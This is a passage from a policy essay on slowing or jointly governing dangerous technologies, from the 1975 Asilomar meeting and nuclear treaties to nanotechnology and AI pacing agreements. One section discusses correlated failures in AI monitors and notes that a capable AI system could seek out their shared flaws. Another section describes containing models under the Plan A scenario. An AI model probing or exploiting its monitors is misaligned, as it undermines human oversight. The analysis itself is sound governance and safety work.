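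In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced most of the moratorium with graded containment, which matched each type of experiment to one of four levels of laboratory precaution according to its estimated risk. Researchers doing the riskier types would also have to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The participants kept the moratorium on a few experiments, such as those with DNA from highly dangerous germs. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its funding, and relaxed them over the following years as the risks came to look smaller.

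A safeguard can control the pace of research. The weakened bacteria did not exist at the time of the conference, so some experiments had to wait for them. The microbiologist Roy Curtiss and his team spent more than a year producing a strain that could not grow without nutrients supplied in the laboratory, and the National Institutes of Health certified it in 1976. The condition for going ahead was specific enough that researchers could work toward it and an outside body could check whether it had been met.

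But biologists had unusual advantages. The field was small, its members wanted to publish, and a few agencies paid for most of the work. Waiting delayed their research by months, and hardly anyone except the Soviet government expected to use the results in war. Soviet scientists attended Asilomar at about the time their government was setting up Biopreparat, and the Soviet weapons programme later engineered antibiotic-resistant germs, work that the 1974 letter had asked scientists to postpone. Graded containment, which worked for researchers who feared an accident, did not restrain a state that wanted a weapon.

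The case is also only weak evidence that the delay prevented harm, because most of the feared dangers turned out to be small. It is stronger evidence that a moratorium can end by agreement, and that the people who called it can loosen the rules without losing control of the work.

### The test ban of 1963

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allowed underground explosions as long as no radioactive debris crossed a border. The treaty took effect in October, so the counts below for the earlier period include some tests made under it.

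| Country | Tests to the end of 1963 | Tests from 1964 | Yearly average, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 347 | 683 | 18 and 24 |
| Soviet Union | 221 | 494 | 15 and 18 |
| Britain | 23 | 22 | 2 and 1 |
| Total | 591 | 1,199 | |

The averages run from each country's first test to its last, and the two superpowers tested more often after the treaty than before it. But they stopped testing in the atmosphere, and much less radioactive fallout reached people. France and China did not sign the treaty and tested in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

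The three governments had first tried to ban all tests. The seismic instruments of the time could not reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union would accept no more than three. They settled on a smaller ban that was easier to verify, covering only the environments that each side could monitor from outside the other's borders. This still allowed the underground tests that made the weapons more dangerous. American engineers used them to develop the small warheads that later let one missile attack several targets.

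The treaty succeeded in protecting public health, which was what most of the protesters against fallout had wanted. It did little to slow the arms race, and may have made a complete ban harder to get by removing the harm that people could see. American military leaders supported it only on condition that the government keep up a vigorous programme of underground tests, which remained legal. Anyone proposing to limit one kind of AI development might similarly have to accept more of the kinds that remain legal.

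### When the smaller ban is easier

The test ban was easy to verify because the forbidden tests differed physically from the permitted ones. An explosion in the air spreads radioactive dust that an aircraft can collect thousands of miles away. The ban was also easy to accept because testing underground served almost as well. But if permitted work is a good substitute for forbidden work, the danger can grow through the permitted work instead.

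A narrow ban works better when few people want what it forbids. Most countries have banned human cloning, while much other research on embryos continues, and Sandberg attributes the success of these bans mainly to low demand. In the 1990s, the United States allowed exports of weak encryption but restricted exports of strong encryption. Demand for strong encryption was high, programmers could easily copy the methods across borders, and the controls largely failed. Sandberg concludes that bans tend to hold when the technology needs large, visible equipment and a single authority can enforce them, although he found none that worked perfectly.

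A ban on part of a technology can be harder to enforce than a ban on all of it. If the permitted work uses the same equipment and staff as the forbidden work, inspectors can't treat the equipment as evidence of a violation. A state with a legal enrichment plant has an innocent explanation for nearly everything a bomb programme would need. Similarly, a company allowed to train AI models up to a certain level of ability would have an innocent explanation for the chips, engineers and code needed to train a forbidden model. It would also already be close to the limit if it decided to cheat.

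A smaller ban has two advantages that do not depend on verification. The members give up less, so they have less reason to cheat or leave. They can also wait to decide what to hold back until they know more about the danger. The biologists at Asilomar could grade experiments by risk because they had been doing similar work for a few years. Negotiators who tried to list the dangerous forms of nanotechnology today would mostly be guessing.

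### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published Plan A, a detailed scenario in which the United States and China manage the pace of AI together. The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed small parts of it, summarises it in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The scenario assumes that the American government makes only good decisions, while other governments follow their own interests and cheat when doing so benefits them. It is therefore meant to show that a good outcome is possible, and its dates are not a forecast.

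| Period | What the two governments do | Condition for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2020s | Take joint control of new AI chips, trace the existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides audit | Each side can see what the other's data centres are doing |
| Early 2030s | Let companies train more capable models under a ceiling on capability | Both governments raise the ceiling at the same time and by the same amount |
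| Mid-2030s | Pause when models match the ablest humans, and set them to work on making AI safe | Great confidence that the systems have the goals people intended |
| About 2040 | Give trusted AI systems the final say over a few decisions, such as the launch of nuclear weapons | A safety method that would provably work for superintelligence |

Existing companies would still train the models and sell their services, and people everywhere could use them. Other countries would follow the same rules in return for access and a share of the wealth. Plan A is thus mostly a guidance agreement, but at every stage it forbids anything above the ceiling, and during the pause it forbids superintelligence altogether.

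A ceiling on capability, unlike a limit on training compute, does not become out of date when algorithms improve. But a model's abilities are hard to predict, so a company might discover that it had crossed the ceiling only after it had built the model. Plan A tries to make such an overshoot survivable. The models would run in guarded buildings with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor them and report anything suspicious to people. Astral Codex Ten accepts that none of this would contain a true superintelligence. The ceiling therefore has to stay far enough below that level for an overshoot to be harmless, and nobody knows how far that is.

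The plan also has to account for undetected chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. A country with a million chips could still hide 15,000, nearly a thousand times as many as the draft agreement on superintelligence would allow in one unmonitored cluster. If training methods improved threefold each year, those 15,000 chips could do after about four years what the whole million could do at the start. This would not necessarily put the country ahead, because the declared projects would also have advanced under a rising ceiling. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

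Guidance has an advantage over a fixed limit because a cheat has to overtake rivals who are still advancing. Plan A loses this advantage in the mid-2030s, when the declared projects stop. From then on, a secret project has a fixed target, and the main danger is the shrinking catch-up window that Gan calculated for a pause.

Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons why an international agreement on AI should not slow progress too much. One is that treaties collapse. The limits on American and Russian long-range weapons lasted a few decades and expired in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. Better chips and algorithms might also eventually let an ordinary university train dangerous AI. Waiting would also delay AI that might help prevent wars and engineered pandemics. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the governments should get what they want from the agreement within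 a decade or two.

The condition for ending the pause is much vaguer than certifying a strain of bacteria. In the best case, researchers would build a new kind of AI with a mathematical proof of its safety that both governments could check. Otherwise, each government would have to judge whether the evidence was good enough. The researchers would also rely on work by AI systems that they did not yet fully trust. Alexander writes of about ten years for this research, though the dates in the scenario leave closer to five. He would wait until 2100 if the trusted systems said they needed that long. A pause with such a vague condition could easily turn into suppression, or end early because one government was tired of waiting.

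Controlling the pace of AI also leads Plan A to control much else. If AI made the American economy grow by 150 percent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 percent, the United States would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years and could overpower China without breaking any rule about AI. The plan therefore confines the fastest growth to special zones that all sides monitor, and uses the same zones to watch for new biological weapons. Each of these further bans needs its own definition and inspectors.

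### Amodei's steps and the US-China dialogue

Some people who run AI companies have proposed a slower pace. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sets out three steps: companies would let independent evaluators work inside them, then coordinate with one another on how fast to advance, and governments would cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

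The first step is the easiest because it slows nobody down. Evaluators inside a company could supply the tests that a later agreement would need, but they can only observe until someone decides what happens after a failed test. The second step includes the smaller ban. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may break competition law, and a company that slows down alone may lose customers to its competitors. A pledge among American companies would also leave out their Chinese rivals, so the second step probably depends on at least some progress with the third.

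The American and Chinese governments began talks that same month. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes a White House statement that the two countries had set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of what President Trump prefers to call super intelligence. They also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, without defining an incident, and promised another exchange by November. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

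The first round had already taken place in September, during trade talks in the United States led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan's UDN, reports that the two sides set the next round for 27 November. Bessent had said earlier that month that he expected them to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Comparing them would be a modest but useful start, because two governments cannot make a safeguard a condition for going ahead until they agree on how to test it.

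Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, eight days before that round was due. Trump announced afterwards that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement that the presidents had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations.

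The Chinese account is more general. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should communicate better about AI safety and keep AI under human control, but it mentions neither the guardrails nor the military limit. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* confirms that the limit appears in no written statement from the talks. In November 2024, by contrast, both governments stated in writing that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

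The military understanding between Trump and Xi is a narrower ban that is particularly hard to define and verify. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained which operations count as major, how much a human must do, or how anyone would check. An officer who approves every recommendation within two seconds is involved in the decision but has little time to judge it. A weapon that waits for human approval may look the same as one that doesn't, and a government could remove the approval step by changing the software on the first day of a war. Each side may still want to comply, because a machine that starts a war by mistake also endangers the country that owns it.

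Neither the dialogue nor the understanding yet limits how fast either country develops AI. To agree on a common pace, the United States would have to give up at least some of its lead. Bessent said in an interview that this lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the presidents met, the US government tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

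## Joint development and shared defences

Rivals who cannot agree on a common pace could still develop the technology together. Drexler thought this would be easier to negotiate than arms control, partly because everyone can see whether a joint project works, as when two spacecraft dock, while an arms treaty succeeds when nothing happens. But he warned that the balance between partners with equally fearsome weapons would be unstable.

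Suppose two states have 100 missiles each, every missile carries one warhead, and each warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying an enemy missile in its silo. A state that attacks first uses all its missiles to destroy about 80, leaving its victim with 20 and itself with none. If every missile carries ten warheads instead, the attacker can fire ten missiles, destroy about 80, and still have 90 missiles to its victim's 20. The two sides start out equal in both cases, but in the second each has a strong reason to shoot first and knows that the other does too.

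### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear work, from the uranium mines onward. The plan grew out of a report by a group under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, which had concluded that inspectors could not police a world in which every government ran its own nuclear industry. If the authority alone could run dangerous plants, any other such plant would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to work out what it was for. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that a government that seized the ones on its territory would gain no great advantage.

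Baruch added that states should face punishment for violations and that no Security Council member should be able to veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted states to outlaw and destroy the bombs first and set up controls later, and he insisted on keeping the veto. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

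Neither side could accept the other's order of steps. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and give up its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was arming. Better terms might not have helped, since Stalin already had a bomb programme and probably would not have given it up.

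Drexler advises inviting rivals to take part, on the grounds that even a refused invitation would reassure them. The failure of the Baruch Plan also counts against this advice. The Soviet government treated Baruch's offer as an attempt to preserve the American nuclear monopoly, and such an offer is unlikely to reassure a rival that would be weaker during the transition.

### How an active shield would work

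Drexler's remedy for instability was the active shield. He devised it to stop dangerous replicators, then applied the idea to the more conventional problem of defence against nuclear missiles. A missile shield's sensors would detect a launch, perhaps of a thousand missiles at once, and its computers would assess whether the launch looked like an attempted first strike. If it did, the shield would destroy the missiles with lasers or homing projectiles.

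The shield's builders would make it fire only at massive flights of missiles, so that nobody could use it offensively, such as to blockade space or shoot down a rival's defences. They could also make it unable to tell whose missiles it was firing at, and no general would command it from day to day. It would protect each side from the other, as a sea or a mountain range did in earlier wars.

Another advantage of the rule about massive flights is that the shield would not protect an attacker from a small retaliation. Ordinary missile defences work best against small attacks, so they are most useful to a state that has struck first and faces only its victim's remaining missiles. A shield that ignored small flights would stop a first strike of a thousand missiles but let a retaliation of fifty through. An attacker might respond by launching many groups, each just too small to trigger the shield.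 To prevent this, the builders could count launches over several hours, but the shield might then stop some of the retaliation as well.

Other nations would have to confirm that the shield had these limits. Drexler thought their inspectors could learn what the system would do without learning how to make it, since "know-what isn't the same as know-how". But disclosures that reassure rivals by revealing what triggers the shield also help them plan an attack that doesn't trigger it.

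The limits would also have to last, because a government that controlled the shield's software could remove them just before an attack. Drexler wanted the institutions in charge to have objectives that were very hard to change, but a shield that is hard to alter is also hard to correct after a mistake.

A shield against replicators would consist of nanomachines that hunt them much as white blood cells hunt bacteria. Engineers would develop it by staging an arms race in sealed laboratories, with some teams designing replicators and others designing defences, until they found the minimum defence that would reliably win. They would then test it in Earthlike environments in space.

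Drexler had several reasons for thinking that defence could win:

- Cells have resisted viruses, and bodies have resisted bacteria, through a billion years of evolution.
- Defenders fight on home ground, with prepared positions, local knowledge, stockpiles and allies.
- Automated engineering systems that worked a million times faster than people could put a million years of development into a shield in a single year.

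The biological evidence is weaker than it looks, because only species whose defences worked have survived to be studied. An immune system can also save a species while failing many of its members, as when plague killed perhaps a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth century. Drexler grants that failures have been common. The argument from fast engineering holds only while the leading force stays far enough ahead that attackers lack similar systems.

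### Telling defence from attack

In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis asked when states could make themselves safe without frightening others. He thought it depended on whether attack or defence had the advantage, and on whether others could tell defensive arms from offensive ones.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Others cannot tell the arms apart | Even peaceful states must prepare to attack, which makes this the most dangerous case | States alarm one another, but each can protect itself without arming heavily |
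| Others can tell the arms apart | Peaceful states can show their intentions, but an aggressor may still gain by striking | Peaceful states can protect themselves without threatening anyone, which makes this the safest case |

Drexler hoped that active shields would bring about the safest case. But a defence that cannot be used to attack may still make it safer for its owner to attack with other weapons.

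Suppose two states have 1,000 warheads each, and one builds a defence that can stop 200. The defence would do little against an attack by all 1,000. But if its owner strikes first and destroys 85 percent of the rival's warheads, the defence can stop the remaining 150. The rival would have good reason to see the defence as preparation for an attack and to build more missiles. American officials made a similar argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967, but he found it hard to accept that a defence could be the problem.

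By 1972 the Soviet government had accepted limits on missile defences. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each side two defensive sites with up to 100 interceptors each, which the two governments later reduced to one site. The treaty also banned the development and testing of space-based missile defences, so it would have forbidden the United States to build Drexler's shield against missiles. Over the thirty years it lasted, the treaty probably did more for stability than the defence it suppressed would have done. Drexler could fairly reply that the treaty's logic applies to a defence that protects only one side. A shield that also protected the rival's missiles would have weakened a first strike.

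President Reagan wanted to build a large missile defence and offered to share it with the Soviet Union. At a summit in Reykjavik in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev said he could not take the offer seriously because the United States would not even share dairy equipment. The two leaders discussed abolishing nuclear weapons but parted without an agreement, mainly because Reagan would not limit missile defence tests to the laboratory.

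Gorbachev had good reason to doubt the offer. A country that promises to share a defence does not have to do so until the defence works, and by then it has less need of the other side's goodwill. A later president could also have broken the promise. Sharing the system would have let Soviet engineers study it for weaknesses, which gave American officials a reason not to go through with it. Rivals that build a defence together from the start do not have to trust such a promise, but they have to share sensitive technology much earlier.

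### How much warning replicators would give

How well a shield worked would depend on how much warning there was. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) calculates how fast replicators could consume the living world. He estimates that the smallest workable replicator would contain about 70 million atoms and could copy itself in about 100 seconds. Under ideal conditions, the descendants of one replicator could consume all living matter in about two hours. Replicators released in one place and carried by the wind would take several weeks to spread around the world, but an attacker who released them in a million places could cut this to 40 minutes.

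Waste heat sets a tighter limit on how fast replicators could work. Rearranging a kilogram of living matter would release about 100 megajoules, and the Earth has about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of it, so the total heat would be about 5 × 10²³ joules. In Freitas's simplified model, a planet 4°C warmer than normal sheds about 10¹⁶ watts more than it receives from the Sun. At that rate, the heat would take about 20 months to escape. Faster replicators would heat the planet more, so satellites could detect them sooner.

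This estimate depends heavily on how efficient the replicators are.

| Heat released per kilogram built | Time to consume the biosphere with 4°C of warming |
|---|---|
| 100 megajoules | 20 months |
| 10 megajoules | 2 months |
| 1 megajoule | 6 days |
| 0.1 megajoule | 14 hours |

Freitas uses the highest figure because nobody knows how to build anything close to the most efficient machines, and even living things release about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix. Drexler thought that 0.1 megajoule might be possible in theory, and anyone who wanted to avoid detection would have a reason to try to reach that figure.

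Airborne replicators would give much less warning. They could build copies of themselves from carbon dioxide and water vapour, using sunlight for energy. Freitas calculates that the smallest ones able to survive ultraviolet light would multiply enough to block 1 percent of sunlight after 1.85 days and nearly all of it after 2 days. If defenders noticed them only at 1 percent, they would have about 3.5 hours to respond.

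More sensitive instruments would give defenders only limited extra time, because the replicators multiply exponentially. At the same growth rate, a dust monitor that could detect a population a million times smaller would give them about 14 hours, only four times as long, so they would need to have the defence in place beforehand. Freitas describes a million launch sites, each with 88 kilograms of non-replicating nanomachines that carry fine nets through the air. One sweep of the atmosphere would take about a day, and the replicators would have darkened the sky by then. But they would grow much more slowly once they had blocked their own sunlight, so the defenders could still catch up. A denser net might finish a sweep in 15 minutes.

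Freitas finds that defenders have an advantage while an attacker's replicators are still multiplying. Defenders can stockpile their own machines in advance and use them only to attack, and destroying a complex machine usually takes fewer resources than building one. If a defensive machine can find and destroy a replicator in 10 seconds, and a replicator takes 100 seconds to copy itself, defenders need only a tenth of the replicators' mass to stop their growth. But an attacker could let the replicators multiply quietly and then switch them all to destruction at once, which would leave the stockpile as the defenders' only advantage.

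Freitas imagines 100 billion monitors inside every human body, checking each cell about once a day to find hidden machines before they switched. Another 10²¹ would check the cells of animals, plants and fungi about once a year. They would fill about 1,000 cubic metres and use 10 gigawatts. But whoever controlled them would have machines inside every person, which is close to the universal policing that Drexler called roughly as dangerous as the threat it was meant to stop.

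Freitas recommended combining defensive measures, such as satellite monitoring and research on countermeasures, with an immediate international moratorium on building machines that can forage and replicate on their own. Software simulations and safer kinds of replication would remain legal. This selective delay would support the defences by leaving fewer hostile replicators to stop.

### When states have the assemblers

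Freitas's defenders face enemies who start with a few hidden machines, but a state could use the resources of a whole country to build weapons. *Nanotechnology and International Security*, by the physicist Mark Gubrud, argues that two such states could not keep a stable armed peace. If their factories could double in number every 15 minutes, a state that started an hour late would be behind by 16 to 1. So each would want to start building as soon as it suspected the other had started, and both might use up their available materials within a day.

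Gubrud also thinks it would be hard to keep the finished weapons from fighting. Swarms of small machines from both sides would mingle at sea and in orbit. As their numbers grew, enemies would be closer together, and a surprise attack would take less time to reach its targets. Even machines programmed to retaliate automatically might respond too late. He adds that a state could use assemblers to dig shelters for its whole population in days. If these protected people from a limited nuclear attack, they would alarm rivals for the same reason missile defences did.

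He also doubts Drexler's idea that a single leading force would have time to build shields before anyone else caught up. He expects several countries to develop assemblers at about the same time. A country that spent enormous sums might gain a lead of a few years at most, and its leaders would probably not dare to attack a rival with a large nuclear arsenal.

Gubrud therefore puts arms control ahead of shields. He accepts that a complete ban on using assemblers to make weapons would be hard to verify, but thinks states could let others check for large stocks of weapons and the facilities needed to produce them. He also wants a worldwide ban on weapons in orbit and on ground-based weapons aimed at objects in space. He wants agreement on who owns the resources of the sea and space before anyone can reach them. He thinks countries would eventually need a single international security system,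 though each could keep its own local laws.

By Gubrud's own figures, monitoring alone would give states little time to respond. If a state can build an arsenal in a day, inspectors who find no weapons today can't offer much assurance that there will be none tomorrow. The limit on facilities would help only while assemblers needed special ones, and he expects advanced assemblers to build whatever they need. He concedes that a weak agreement would probably collapse in a serious crisis, so states would have to stop threatening one another first. Drexler set no condition this demanding for his shields, though he relied on a lead that Gubrud considers unlikely.

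### Drexler's later strategy

*Unbounding the Future*, a 1991 book by Drexler, Chris Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, describes a race led by Japan, without a Soviet enemy. In the scenario, published by the Foresight Institute, the competitors have been at peace for many years. They keep their work secret for commercial reasons at first, and military programmes grow out of this secrecy. Strategists then discover many ways in which the most advanced power could safely disarm the others. Defences against equally advanced weapons "seem possible in principle, but not in time". A shield against older missiles looks practical, because its builders would have far better technology and a thousandfold cost advantage, but it would make the leader more threatening by removing the other powers' nuclear deterrent. The scenario suggests that even friendly countries should start cooperating before commercial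 secrecy turns into military secrecy.

In 1986, Drexler wanted the democracies to keep a comfortable lead. But his more recent *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which sums up 27 articles written over two years, argues that nobody has good reason to be confident of winning an AI race. Rivals cannot know how fast algorithms will improve, what others have developed in secret, or how a conflict between AI systems would end. Drexler therefore wants rivals to use AI to design and build defensive systems together, quickly and on a very large scale, until attack becomes pointless. Structured transparency would let each side check that the systems were defensive and that the other was not preparing to strike.

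This plan depends on whether people can direct AI systems far more capable than themselves. Drexler would organise such systems much as large institutions organise people. Several would propose competing plans and criticise one another's, and people would choose among the plans with advice from other systems. Specialised systems would carry out limited tasks with fixed budgets, and others would monitor the results. He argues that a system with a bounded task has no need to gather power or resist correction, and that diverse systems with opposing roles would find it hard to conspire.

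The safety of this arrangement depends on how independently the monitors fail. If three monitors each miss a harmful plan 10 percent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss it only once in 1,000 times. But if a shared flaw hides 2 percent of harmful plans from all of them, all three will miss a plan more than twenty times as often. Drexler similarly warned in *Engines of Creation* that spare parts are useless if they all have the same design error. Monitors trained on similar data by similar methods may well share flaws, and a capable system could look for them. Companies could also choose to build AI systems that pursue broad goals for long periods, if those proved more profitable than systems with narrow tasks.

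The plan also assumes that defence can grow faster than attack. AI that can design and mass-produce interceptors can do the same for missiles, so more productive capacity does not in itself favour either. Governments would have to choose defences that are hard to use for anything else, such as fortifications or short-range interceptors, and build them at the same rate as each other. If one side finished its defences a year before the other, it could attack during that year with little fear of retaliation, so a plan for shared defences would need its own agreement on pace.

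### AI in cyber security and biology

AI already helps both attackers and defenders find weaknesses in software. In August 2025 the US military research agency DARPA finished a two-year contest for systems that find and repair flaws automatically. In the final, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Three months later Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese government had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations. The AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work, though the attackers broke into only a few of their targets.

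These results show that AI makes both kinds of work easier, but they don't show which side gains more. That probably depends on how quickly people install repairs. If both sides can find a flaw within an hour and a hospital takes a month to install the repair, attackers have almost the whole month to exploit it. Software companies can do better with a new program, because they can search it for flaws before releasing it. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* predicts that AI will increasingly write programs together with mathematical proofs that they work correctly. This would give defenders a more lasting advantage, but a proof covers only the properties that someone thought to specify, and it cannot stop an employee from giving away a password.

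Biology is harder for defenders, since a virus spreads by itself but health workers have to vaccinate people one at a time. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check orders for dangerous sequences. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI design tools could rewrite the genes for known toxins so that this software missed many of the new versions. The team had tested the designs only on computers. Developers updated the software before the study appeared, and it then caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work.

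A defence that catches 97 percent of attempts may still be weak against someone who can keep trying. If a customer sent 50 dangerous designs to a company whose screening software judged each independently, the chance that at least one would pass would be 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or 78 percent. The company could reduce this risk by refusing all further orders after the first alarm, but the customer might then go to a company that did not screen orders.

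Good masks, air filters and ultraviolet lamps work against many airborne germs, including new ones, without anyone having to identify the germ, and nobody can use them as weapons. They come close to Drexler's idea of protecting without threatening. A state that had equipped only its own population might still be more willing to release a germ, but these devices are cheap and simple enough for states to share widely.

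### A joint AI project

Some proposals would have governments develop advanced AI together. In the scheme Finke describes, members would combine their work in one project while limits continued to apply to everyone outside it. Without competitors, the project could spend more on safety research, and its members could restrict it further if necessary. Finke notes that this reduces the danger only indirectly, by giving the project more time and money to prepare. The scheme would also require perhaps unprecedented cooperation, and a successful project might become powerful compared with any one of its members.

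A project among allies would be easier to set up. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes four institutions for governing and developing advanced AI, including a US-led partnership of companies and allied governments. This is close to Drexler's original idea of cooperating democracies as the leading force. The partnership would end the race among its members but not the race with China, which might see it as a larger and more dangerous rival.

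A worldwide project would face many of the problems of the Baruch Plan. The leading countries would have to decide when to hand over their own models, and the others would have to accept inspection before they received much in return. Members would also disagree about whether any of them could veto a punishment or stop the project. The project would lack one of the plan's safeguards, which was the time a government would have needed to make bombs after seizing a nuclear plant. A government that copied the project's best model could use it at once on its own chips. Every member would therefore be much closer to a breakout than if it had stayed outside, so the project would have to guard its models from the governments that owned it.

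Rivals have found it easier to develop ways of checking on one another. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues that countries have good reason to cooperate on verification technology, because each gains when the others adopt it too. It suggests that a government project on verification could work with groups in Britain, the United States and France. Its main precedent is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists tested ways of measuring each other's underground nuclear explosions. Neither country had to share a weapon or trust a promise about the future. The experiment helped settle a long dispute over how to check the 150-kiloton limit on such tests. The treaty that set the limit came into force in 1990, sixteen years after the two countries signed it.

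## Political and strategic pressure for agreements

Governments can neglect a workable agreement for years if nobody presses them to act. Drexler expected citizens to supply that pressure, but several steps come between a campaign and a treaty. A movement makes a demand, and officials begin to fear losing votes, money or allies if they ignore it. They then give their negotiators a mandate, and the negotiators need a text that the other government will accept and that, for an American treaty, two thirds of the Senate will approve. People with other aims can change the proposal at every stage. Officials also tend to look for the easiest step that calms the public, which may do little to reduce the danger.

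### The Nuclear Freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms control researcher, wrote a short appeal asking the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to carry them. The appeal covered both countries, so Drexler's objection to local suppression did not apply. People could also understand the appeal without knowing anything about warheads.

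The nuclear freeze campaign grew quickly. In June 1982, up to a million people marched in New York against the arms race. That autumn, nine of the ten states that held referendums on the freeze approved it. About 70 percent of Americans supported a freeze in polls, but support fell sharply when pollsters added that the Soviet Union might cheat without being caught.

Congress was harder to persuade to support a nuclear freeze. The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution in August 1982 by 204 votes to 202. It passed one in May 1983 by 278 to 149, after amending it so that the freeze would lapse unless reductions followed. The resolution was not binding, and three weeks later the House approved funding for the MX, a new ten-warhead missile that a freeze would have forbidden. The Senate rejected the freeze that October by 58 to 40. A freeze treaty would have needed 67 votes in favour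 if every senator voted. In 1984 President Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze.

Robert McFarlane, who became Reagan's national security adviser, later said that the White House had seen the nuclear freeze movement as a threat to congressional support for new weapons and to Reagan's re-election. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf credits the movement with pushing the administration into talks on long-range weapons in 1982. The historian Lawrence Wittner goes further and gives antinuclear movements around the world much of the credit for the disarmament that followed. David Meyer, who studies protest movements, gives the freeze movement less credit, arguing that politicians took up its demand and turned it into a milder one they could accept.

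In 1987 the two countries agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles, and the treaty was very different from what the campaign had asked for.

| | Freeze proposal | Treaty of 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | Stop | No limit |
| Production of warheads | Stop | No limit |
| New long-range missiles and bombers | Stop | No limit |
| Existing ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Keep | Destroy all of them, 2,692 in total |

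The main idea of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty came from Reagan's "zero option" of November 1981, under which NATO would cancel its planned intermediate-range missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped the ones it already had. Huge crowds were then protesting in European cities against the NATO missiles. Some of Reagan's advisers liked the offer because they expected the Soviet government to refuse it, which it did at first. When Mikhail Gorbachev accepted something very similar in 1987, the United States could hardly withdraw its own proposal. The Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5.

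Public pressure probably better explains why Reagan made the offer than why Gorbachev accepted it. Reagan's supporters argue that Gorbachev agreed because NATO had deployed its missiles in 1983 and so had something to trade. A freeze in 1982 would have prevented that deployment and left the Soviet missiles in place. If they are right, the treaty depended partly on the freeze movement's defeat. But Gorbachev also wanted to cut military spending and improve relations with the West, and there is no way to know whether he would have agreed without the NATO deployment.

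The campaign against nuclear weapons could put pressure only on governments that tolerated public protest. Soviet authorities harassed and jailed members of a small independent peace group in Moscow. Scientists had more influence in the Soviet Union, because a few could speak to Gorbachev directly and some had discussed arms control with American colleagues for years. A movement against dangerous AI would similarly need ways other than public protest to reach the Chinese government.

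### Asking for a ban

Drexler complained that suppression campaigns waste activists' energy and alienate researchers. The freeze campaign gives some support to the first claim. Its organisers spent several years on a demand that neither government accepted, and many supporters drifted away after the House vote. But the freeze campaign helped bring about talks that a campaign for the zero option might not have, since few people would have marched for a limit on one class of missile.

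Simple demands are easier to explain, put on a ballot and hold politicians to, but guidance agreements are inherently complicated. A voter can judge whether a government has banned a technology more easily than whether it has set the right ceiling on capability or chosen the right test for raising it.

A demand for a ban may make a weaker restriction look moderate. Sociologists call this a radical flank effect. Herbert Haines found that outside donors gave much more money to moderate American civil rights groups in the late 1960s, as militant groups gained attention. Radical demands can also hurt moderates if opponents portray the moderates as extremists.

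Even a successful campaign may not control the terms of the resulting agreement. The 1963 nuclear test ban, for example, dealt with fallout but let testing continue underground. Campaigners who want a useful compromise therefore need someone to draft one before officials start looking for a concession.

### Two statements on AI

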